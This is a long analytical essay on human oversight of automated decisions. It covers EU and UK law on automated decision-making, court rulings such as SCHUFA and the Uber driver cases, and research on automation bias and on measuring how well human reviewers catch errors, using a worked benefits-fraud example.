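Koulu doubts that the European Union had thought through what human control could achieve when it wrote its early AI policy. She examined three documents: the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, the expert group's guidelines, and a 2019 communication in which the Commission reused the group's text on oversight almost word for word. She used political scientist Carol Bacchi's method of working backwards from a proposed solution to the problem it implies. For example, a government that responds to unemployment with training courses implies that the unemployed lack skills, rather than that there are too few jobs. Koulu asked what problem with AI is implied by proposing human oversight as the solution.

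Koulu answers that the documents locate the problem in the technology. They describe AI systems as analysing, acting, learning and threatening, but hardly mention the companies that build them or the agencies that buy them. People appear mainly as abstractions, either "the human" in control or the human whose autonomy is in danger. Koulu notes that the documents don't cover what expertise an overseer needs or when one should intervene. The strategy deals with legal concerns through product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and leaves out competition law, which could address the power of the companies involved.

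Koulu also criticises the documents for keeping a false divide between humans and machines. She traces it to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951, in a report on air navigation and traffic control. Fitts assigned judgement and improvisation to people, and speed and computation to machines. Later researchers found that people and machines are hard to separate in practice, since people design the software, supply its data and change how they work because of it. Someone who pictures a human overseeing a machine will overlook most of these people.

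Her reading is persuasive about what the documents emphasise, but it goes too far if it means that they leave people out altogether. One passage she quotes mentions AI systems "and the human beings behind them". The guidelines' idea of human in command covers the decision not to use a system, which only people in an organisation can make, and the group's checklist includes a question about who the overseer is. Accountability is one of the guidelines' seven requirements. Koulu acknowledges that the documents also frame the problem in other ways, and that she assumed that oversight often fails and that the term refers mainly to operators. Her analysis is a close reading of three texts, and someone who began with different assumptions might notice different things.

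There is also a good case for one kind of divide between people and software, because software can contribute to a decision but can't apologise, feel shame or lose its job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to keep people answerable. If nobody expects blame, people have less reason to prevent harm. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation. People who have been wronged want to direct their anger at someone who deserves it, and may look for a scapegoat if nobody is answerable.

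The two positions are compatible if we separate who does the work from who answers for it. An agency can name a person who must explain a fraud decision even if nobody can separate what people and software each contributed to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for this because it treats people and machines as a single system but requires that the system's decisions be traceable to a human. Koulu's strongest remaining point is that holding overseers responsible may be unfair to them.

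### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this unfairness a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument suggested too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. They controlled the flow of cooling water but couldn't observe the fact they most needed to know. As Koulu reports, Elish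 shows that people attributed the accident to human error although it had a complex set of causes, including the design of the system.

Elish argues that law helps create crumple zones. Aviation certification, for example, recognises only mechanical failure as a fault of the machine, so when a pilot and automation share control and nothing has broken, only the pilot can be blamed. Wilson and colleagues point to a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn. The directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say there was a "human in the loop" without being more specific.

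An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The legal process focused on the operator in the driving seat, who could have braked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber and the state authorities also bear some moral responsibility, because Uber chose to test unfinished technology on public roads and the authorities allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

The idea of a crumple zone can lead people to excuse too much, though. American accident investigators found that the Uber operator had been looking at a phone, so the operator was also at fault. Blaming the nearest person is a mistake when it stops people from looking for others who are responsible, or when that person could not have done better. The tracing condition helps tell these cases apart. If a caseworker wrongly confirms a flag, one should ask whether they knew how often flags are wrong, had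 time to check and were free to disagree. If not, most of the blame belongs to the managers who set up the review.

### Oversight as a human capacity

Some recent authors think the search for the right checkpoint is too narrow. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that laws assume people can oversee AI but provide no way for them to learn how. They describe oversight as a capacity that combines knowledge of AI, ethical discernment and an awareness of human needs, including needs that conflict or do harm. Schools, professional training and lifelong learning would develop it throughout society, so that people in many roles would notice when a system needs attention. Xie and Cullen expect this capacity to last longer than rules that need rewriting for each new technology.

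This is a sensible correction to job descriptions with no more detail than "oversee the system." It also fits the tracing condition, which depends on training. But Xie and Cullen offer a theoretical framework without results, and describe its measures and validation as work in progress. Until they define the capacity precisely enough to measure, nobody can show that it improves oversight. If trained people kept missing errors, a defender could say they hadn't developed enough of the capacity.

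Parts of the proposal would be easy to test. The benefits agency could send a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers on a course, then give all of its caseworkers the same 500 flagged claims, 60 of which investigators already know are fraudulent. It could compare how many of the 440 honest claimants each group cleared and how many frauds each let through. The larger claim, that education throughout society would make AI governance more durable, would take decades to test and has no obvious comparison group.

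Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, go further and call oversight under the AI Act an "institutionalized fiction" that symbolises human control. They argue that people can't meaningfully watch what an AI system does, because it works with strings of numbers that only other machines can read. They propose that the public contest such systems together, and they built an art installation where visitors can rehearse this. The argument seems too strong, since the agency can discover that 88% of its flags are wrong without reading any numbers inside the model. The installation also can't show whether contesting a system changes it. An agency could find out more by counting how often claimants dispute a flag, how often they win, and whether it then corrects the score for everyone else.

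## Do fundamental rights require a human decision-maker?

Claimants can dispute a flag only if the law gives them a way to. Many people think this should include a right to have a human decide. Neither the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights nor the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly contains such a right. The Charter protects personal data, the right to be heard before an authority takes an adverse measure, and access to an independent court. Its drafters probably assumed that officials and judges would be people. The closest to an explicit right is Article 22 of the GDPR, which is ordinary legislation, so lawmakers can change it.

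### Four different claims

People who ask for "a human decision" may want any of four things:

| Claim | What a claimant with a stopped payment would get |
|---|---|
| **Not to be judged by a machine alone** | A person decides before the payment stops |
| **Human review afterwards** | A person can restore the payment |
| **To be heard** | Someone has to consider the claimant's side |
| **Reasons one can contest** | The claimant learns why the payment stopped, in enough detail to argue |

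An agency can satisfy some of these claims without the others. A caseworker who confirms a flag without explanation satisfies only the claim not to be judged by a machine alone. Software could explain a flag clearly and recalculate the score when the claimant corrects a mistake, without anyone at the agency taking part.

The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI proposed different levels of human involvement for different decisions. In its examples, Koulu reports, a person would make every decision to reject a social security application, while an automated system could refuse a credit card as long as a person could review the refusal afterwards. Someone without savings can't wait weeks for a review, so the timing of the review can matter more to them than who makes the decision.

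### Article 22, step by step

The idea is older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing judgements of human behaviour on automated profiles, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a forerunner of Article 22.

The current rule applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble also gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

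Lawmakers phrased the rule as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, but Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that it operates as a general prohibition, so an agency has to comply even if no claimant objects. The agency also can't avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm". Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider information besides the computer's result.

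The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may decide by machine alone if:

1. the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or
3. the person has explicitly consented.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people have at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the Court of Justice has since held that they must include at least these three rights.

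The exceptions therefore replace a human decision with human review. A parliament could authorise the benefits agency to stop payments automatically, leaving claimants without money until a person reviewed their case.

Article 22 also leaves a gap, because neither it nor its safeguards apply when a caseworker plays a meaningful part in each decision. Levitina warns that an organisation could also read the rule narrowly to avoid telling people about the automated part at all, which would make violations very hard to detect. She would require organisations to tell people about automation in every case and to describe how much the human contributes. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a person made the decision.

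### Reviewing passengers

The Court of Justice gave its most detailed account of human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), in June 2022. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the national law implementing an EU directive on air passenger data. Airlines send booking data to a national unit. To find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, the unit's computers compare the data with police databases and with criteria describing suspicious travel. The directive keeps humans in the loop by requiring staff to review each match individually before they pass it to the police.

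The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated checks were false matches. It upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Member states must give the units enough staff and provide reviewers with clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound. Reviewers must document their work so that others can check whether it is lawful. If the human review conflicts with the automated result, the police must, where appropriate, prefer the human review.

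The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It observed that with some AI systems, nobody may be able to establish why a match occurred. The reviewer would then have little basis for assessing the match, and a passenger who went to court might have no effective remedy.

The ruling strongly supports human review but doesn't establish a general right to it. The Court was interpreting a directive that already required human review and criteria fixed in advance, and that involves the surveillance of everyone who flies. Review also helps only passengers whose data produce a match. For the others, the interference lies in the collection of their data, which the Court dealt with separately. It held that states may not keep every passenger's data for five years, and that to keep a passenger's data beyond six months they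 need objective evidence of a link to terrorism or serious crime.

### A score made by one body and used by another

The SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023 matters more for shared infrastructure. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

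If this was right, SCHUFA owed no explanation of an automated decision because it had not made one. The bank had made the decision but couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The Court wanted to avoid this gap in protection, so it interpreted "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

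The judgment moves responsibility from lenders to the credit agency, which can explain the score and correct it for every lender. An agency covered by Article 22 must therefore either fit one of the exceptions or involve a person in producing the score. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, which they had doubted.

The main difficulty is that the Court did not define "draws strongly". Suppose one lender refuses everyone with a score below 90, while another weighs the score against income, savings and a conversation with the applicant. The same score could be an automated decision when the agency sends it to the first lender but not to the second, and the agency may not know how each lender uses it. A lender could also add a brief human check to weaken the claim that it draws strongly on the score, and a court would then have to work out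 whether the check made any difference.

The reasoning could extend to other scores. If a supplier calculates the benefits agency's fraud score and the agency almost always stops a payment when the score is high, the supplier might be making automated decisions too. However, the judgment concerned credit scores and contracts, so extending it would require another case or a cautious regulator.

### Reasons a person can use

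A phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found the customer's credit too poor. Years of litigation over what the credit company had to reveal led to the Court of Justice's judgment in C-203/22 in February 2025.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that this includes a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result.

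For example, the benefits agency might write: "Your score was 74, and we investigate scores above 70. Two recent changes of address added eight points." A claimant who had moved only once could correct the mistake, and one who had moved twice because a landlord sold the house could explain that. A printout of the model's 300 coefficients would be more complete but wouldn't help either claimant.

The Court connected this right to the safeguards in Article 22, since people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. A national law can't give companies a general right to refuse access to protect trade secrets. They must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

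Reasons can also matter to people who have no error to correct. Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, uses the term "cognitive sovereignty" for people's interest in understanding themselves and their surroundings. On this view, a claimant has an interest in knowing why an agency distrusts them, even if the agency is right.

The judgment has practical limits. The right covers automated decisions under Article 22, so it may not help where a person took a real part in the decision. Levitina also points out that some organisations can't explain the systems they bought because they don't understand them. An accurate explanation can also describe a bad rule. Knowing that two changes of address added eight points doesn't establish whether changes of address are a fair sign of fraud.

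### When two reviewers are not enough

Several Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal lost access to their accounts after the company's software detected signs of fraud. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber said that a specialist risk team investigated such cases, and that two team members had to agree before the company permanently deactivated an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this as human involvement and found no breach of Article 22.

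The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the decisions, and that their involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them. Neither the number of reviewers nor the formal rule that they had to agree was decisive.

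*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 over fully automated decisions about drivers. Software had blocked some accounts temporarily for suspected fraud and others permanently for low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers about these decisions. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing, and says that people take part in the decisions today and that drivers can challenge them.

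Hennis argues that an organisation that makes a decision about a person must provide a human who can overturn it, and cannot transfer that duty to a software supplier by contract. This is good advice for the buyer, but after SCHUFA, a supplier whose score largely determines the outcome may also be making a decision, so both organisations may need someone who can review it.

Courts can test for meaningful involvement more easily when an organisation keeps the right records. The benefits agency could record what evidence caseworkers opened, how long they spent on it and how often they disagreed with the score. A low rate of disagreement could mean that caseworkers are rubber-stamping the score or that the score is accurate. In the invented example, though, 88% of flags are wrong, so caseworkers who confirmed nearly all of them could hardly be reviewing them properly.

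### Britain and the EU revise the rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive version. Organisations may generally take significant decisions by machine alone if they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must inform people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data still face restrictions close to the old ones.

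The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. British law thus largely drops the claim not to be judged by a machine alone, but keeps the other three claims. For example, a lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented, but a disability benefits agency that uses health records still faces the stricter conditions.

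The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have settled an argument about the contract exception. On a strict reading of that exception, a lender can't call automation "necessary" if its staff could assess applications by hand. The proposal would have let the lender rely on the exception even then. People would have kept their rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

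The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were cautious about changing the article's structure. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs in March that the governments had dropped the idea, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) draft had reworded the article but again described it as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Its preamble nevertheless kept the Commission's main point about contracts, that an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. This would make little difference to the benefits agency, which relies on legislation rather than contracts, but could matter a great deal to lenders.

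The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft in June. It largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Agreement may take time because there are more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, which the Austrian privacy group noyb analysed in *Ranking*. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still listed the changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. Until the two institutions agree, Article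 22 continues to apply in its original form.

### Discretion and the encounter with a judge

Koulu gives two reasons why law has relied on people. One is discretion. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they leave officials and judges some freedom to consider unusual circumstances. If a claimant files late because they were in hospital, a caseworker can see that the deadline wasn't meant for such cases. Discretion can also be used arbitrarily, so the law restrains it by requiring reasons, allowing appeals and holding judges personally responsible.

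Software tends to move discretion from caseworkers to its designers, who decide in advance which facts count and how much. Koulu describes this as decision-making moving "upstream". She warns against idealising what came before, because internal guidelines and office routines already left caseworkers little freedom.

Her other reason is that people who go to court expect to encounter someone who listens. In research on the psychology of justice, Lind and Tyler found that being able to speak their minds matters to whether people feel heard. Judges use written reasons to show that they have considered what each side said, which matters most to the side that lost. Koulu also takes up the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that apparently inefficient pauses in court procedure may give judges time to think.

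Oversight may preserve neither discretion nor the encounter. Koulu fears that it could become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting rights. Organisations like human oversight partly because it is easy to document, but a computer log can prove only that someone pressed a button, not that they thought about the case. Turning decision-makers into overseers could hasten the loss of discretion if approving the computer's results becomes their whole job. The Uber ruling illustrates this danger.

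The argument is less convincing for routine decisions. Few people would want a hearing about whether an agency added up their rent correctly. Koulu accepts that courts and agencies already make many standard decisions without discretion or a meeting, and that an encounter isn't always important. Bygrave adds that many systems that calculate and pay benefits apply fixed legal rules and have no room for machine learning.

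Human discretion can also fail badly. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did reach human judges, who could have insisted on proportionality years earlier than they did. Dealing with a person gives claimants a valuable chance of mercy or common sense, but it doesn't guarantee either.

Koulu advises asking what a human task achieves before automating it. If a phone call lets claimants explain a discrepancy, the agency should keep some way for them to explain and someone with the power to act on what they say. It can drop a signature that never had any effect.

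### Huq's case for a better machine

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the best-known case against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq examines four possible grounds for such a right: that people decide more accurately across a population, that those affected need to take part and receive reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and that machine decisions have harmful side effects on others. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right, and that concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination usually call instead for an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

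Suppose the caseworkers in the invented example wrongly confirm 440 of the 4,400 mistaken flags, and that a new system working alone would catch as many frauds but wrongly stop only 100 payments. A right to a human decision-maker would then leave 340 more honest people without their income. Someone who defends the right has to explain to those people why having a caseworker decide justified their loss.

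Schwemer and Koivisto's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) also criticises a naive faith in people that runs through EU technology law. They suggest that people may accept human flaws more readily because those flaws are familiar, which could protect bad practices even where well-designed automation would do better.

Huq's argument is strongest against requiring a person to approve every decision, and weaker against the claims to a hearing and to reasons. A system can be accurate on average and still have no information about the hospital stay, because the form had no question about it. A claimant needs some way to add that fact, and at present a person is often best placed to judge whether it matters. The 340 people are a good reason to let the machine make the initial decision, but not to refuse a hearing to the 100 people it wrongs.

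A right to a well-calibrated decision is also hard to enforce. In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For example, about 12% of the claims given a 12% chance of fraud should be fraudulent. To check this, an agency needs to know reliably which claims were fraudulent at every level of the score. The benefits agency investigates only flagged claims, so it can't check the rest without investigating some of them at random. A claimant can't check calibration at all, because their file contains only one outcome.

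Calibration can also hide an uneven burden. Return to the district where half of the wrongful flags fell, and suppose that half of the 1,000 frauds occur there too:

| | The district | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest claimants** | 10,000 | 89,000 |
| **Fraudulent claims** | 500 | 500 |
| **Frauds flagged** | 300 | 300 |
| **Honest claimants flagged** | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 12% | 12% |
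| **Share of frauds caught** | 60% | 60% |
| **An honest claimant's chance of a flag** | 22% | 2.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both places, and the score catches the same share of frauds. But honest people in the district are flagged far more often, because fraud is more common there. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect score can't equalise all three rates when groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs. Someone has to choose which rate matters most, and a right to a well-calibrated decision doesn't determine that choice.

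### What one person's right cannot reach

An honest claimant in that district could exercise every available right and have a caseworker hear their side, explain that their address added ten points, and restore the payment. They still wouldn't know that one in five of their honest neighbours has been flagged, compared with one in 40 elsewhere, because the explanation covers only their own data. To see the pattern, they would need data about thousands of other people, which data protection law normally keeps from them for good reason.

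A successful complaint also needn't change the score. If a tenth of the 4,400 wrongly flagged claimants contest their flags and three quarters of those succeed, the agency corrects 330 decisions and leaves 4,070 uncorrected. The people who contest may also have the most time, confidence or legal help, so the corrections could make the remaining errors fall even more heavily on everyone else.

Article 22 does nothing for the honest people who stopped claiming because they feared an investigation, since the agency made no decision about them that they could contest. It also does little for someone whom several lenders refuse over the same score, since each refusal may be lawful and well explained.

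These limits apply to rights that people exercise one at a time. Fundamental rights can also serve as standards for a whole system if someone has the standing and the evidence to invoke them. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain on people's behalf, and member states may let them act without being asked. Regulators can investigate patterns themselves, and some public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. In the passenger-data case, for example, an association challenged the legislation itself and won limits that apply to every traveller.

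The District Court of The Hague went further in February 2020, when it held that the legislation behind a Dutch system called SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. SyRI let government bodies combine their data to identify people at higher risk of committing benefit or tax fraud, and civil society organisations had sued the state over it. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the public could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The court based its ruling on the legislation and this secrecy, and did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

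## Do human overseers catch errors?

A caseworker's power to restore a payment helps a claimant only if the caseworker can tell when a flag is wrong. Psychologists doubted people could do this kind of work decades before lawmakers began requiring it. Experiments since then roughly show how often overseers succeed, and why people trust a computer too much in some cases and too little in others.

### The ironies of automation

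Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do best implied that designers could give every task to whichever did it better. Critics nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, still warns against it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS says that a combined system can have the weaknesses of both, with people too slow to keep up with the machine and the machine unable to take context into account.

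"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why dividing work between people and machines tends to go wrong. Designers automate what they can, leaving operators with an arbitrary collection of other tasks and the job of watching the machine. But the company installed the machine because it does the work better than the operator. Bainbridge called watching it "an impossible task" because the operator can't check every step in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

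She also described two practical problems. Even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if very little happens. And operators who no longer run a plant by hand lose the skill they need when the automation fails, which is usually when the plant is hardest to run.

The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* extends the point about skill to lawyers who review contracts drafted by AI and rarely write their own. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so the patients may have differed too.

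Bainbridge was writing about machines that outperform their operators. A benefits agency uses a fraud score mainly because a computer can go through 100,000 claims cheaply, and in the invented example 88% of the flags are wrong. Checking a flag is tedious but possible, because a caseworker can phone the claimant or ask for a bank statement and learn things that weren't used to calculate the score. If the caseworker sees only the data that the computer used, checking is much closer to Bainbridge's impossible task.

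### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions, and EDPS describes real systems where one or another was missing:

- **Causal power:** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.
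- **Epistemic access:** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a score for the risk of severe violence by a partner.
- **Self-control:** The overseer can decide what to do and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
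- **Fitting intentions:** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

The first three conditions are also what a person needs to be morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

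The four conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failure of oversight than for predicting one. An overseer has epistemic access only if they know enough to do the job, so a caseworker who misses an obvious error must, by definition, have lacked at least one of them. Researchers have to test real people to find out how often they meet the conditions.

### The evidence up to 2022

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green then compared the oversight these policies call for with research on how people behave, and concluded that the "vast majority" of that research suggests people can't reliably provide it.

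One reason human overseers miss errors is automation bias. It leads people to make omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers who observed live facial recognition in London found that police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

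American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased detention. They were also frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In experiments, people could rarely tell when to depart from an algorithm's advice, so their changes tended to make the results worse.

In the studies Green cites, the usual remedies did little to improve human oversight. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it, and transparency about how a model worked made people worse at noticing its errors. Green therefore wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it, rather than rely on a human overseer to catch its errors.

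"Vast majority" is a reading of the literature, not a count of studies. Sterz and colleagues reviewed some of the same research two years later and called the results mixed, since operators do catch errors in some settings. Many of the experiments gave people only the facts that the algorithm had used. Some jobs are like that, but a caseworker can often phone someone to learn more.

### Sensitivity and threshold

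People can accept wrong advice or reject right advice, and reducing one mistake can make the other more common. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators, provides a way to measure both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers, who must distinguish inaccurate or unfair outputs from acceptable ones.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart) from the threshold (how much evidence the person needs before acting). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two hypothetical forensic analysts who use different AI systems to identify suspects. They could be right equally often while one tends to accuse innocent people and the other tends to miss guilty ones, because the design of each system has shifted its user's threshold.

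Suppose caseworkers review the 5,000 flagged claims, of which 4,400 are honest and 600 are fraudulent. If they clear 60% of the honest claims and mistakenly clear 10% of the fraudulent ones, they remove 2,640 wrong flags and 60 correct ones. Although the review removes most of the wrong flags, 1,760 of the 2,300 flags they confirm, or 77%, still fall on honest people.

Let H be the share of wrong flags they clear and F the share of right flags they clear. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing people who check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c):

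- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Here z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives d′ = 1.53 and c = 0.51. A d′ of zero would mean the caseworkers were guessing, and the positive c means they are reluctant to clear people.

If a manager tells them to be more or less lenient, d′ stays at 1.53 and only the threshold moves:

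| Wrong flags cleared | Honest people still flagged | Frauds cleared by mistake | Implied weight on a cleared fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,760 (40%) | 2,640 | 22 | 35 |
| 2,640 (60%) | 1,760 | 60 | 16 |
| 3,520 (80%) | 880 | 146 | 6.5 |

The last column comes from the formula for the best threshold. A caseworker should clear a flag when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an honest claimant as from a fraudulent one, where:

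β = (right flags ÷ wrong flags) × (harm of clearing a fraud ÷ harm of leaving an honest person flagged)

The first ratio is 600 ÷ 4,400, or 0.14. If the two harms are equal, caseworkers should clear each person unless the evidence favors fraud by more than seven to one. Caseworkers who clear 60% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones are using a β of about 2.2. That β is optimal only if letting one fraud go is about 16 times as bad as leaving one honest person under suspicion. Few agencies would publicly state that weighting, and the caseworkers may not know they are applying it.

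Better evidence raises sensitivity (d′). If bank statements increased d′ to 2.5, the caseworkers could clear about 3,900 of the 4,400 wrong flags and still miss only 60 frauds. Telling caseworkers to "be more careful" can't achieve this, because it only moves their threshold.

Evaluations that count only one kind of error can mislead. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which defends human oversight of AI-assisted social science, counts a project as a failure if a person approves seriously flawed work and as a success if the person detects a flaw and stops the project. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research out of print, but a reviewer who stopped every project, sound or not, would never fail by this measure.

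### The cases that never reach a reviewer

Even the best caseworkers can't catch the 400 frauds that the score missed, because they never see them. Their review can only reduce the number of frauds the agency catches, from 600 to 540 in this example. Nor can reviewers catch any other error that the computer doesn't send to them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, therefore treats the choice of which outputs reach reviewers as part of oversight, alongside the reviewers' competence.

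*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error review in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, where jurisdictions try to keep payment errors below a target. In one version, AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 60% of the real errors among those flags. If staff check only what the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the target. If they also keep some ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 24 do. These success rates are assumed, so the simulation doesn't measure how well real reviewers perform, but it suggests that agencies shouldn't abandon their older checks when they buy a flagging system.

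### Tests with known errors

The most direct way to measure an overseer is to plant errors and count how many the person finds. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI had reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those where it had missed something.

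The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. They often recognised a bad AI assessment without changing their own rating.

The effects are stronger in other experiments. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

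The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

People don't always defer to automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the American military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice, and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were significantly more likely to ignore correct advice (algorithm aversion) than to accept incorrect advice.

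These results are hard to combine into one figure because the tasks differ so much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports similar disagreement about whether time pressure worsens automation bias.

### Professionals and discriminatory advice

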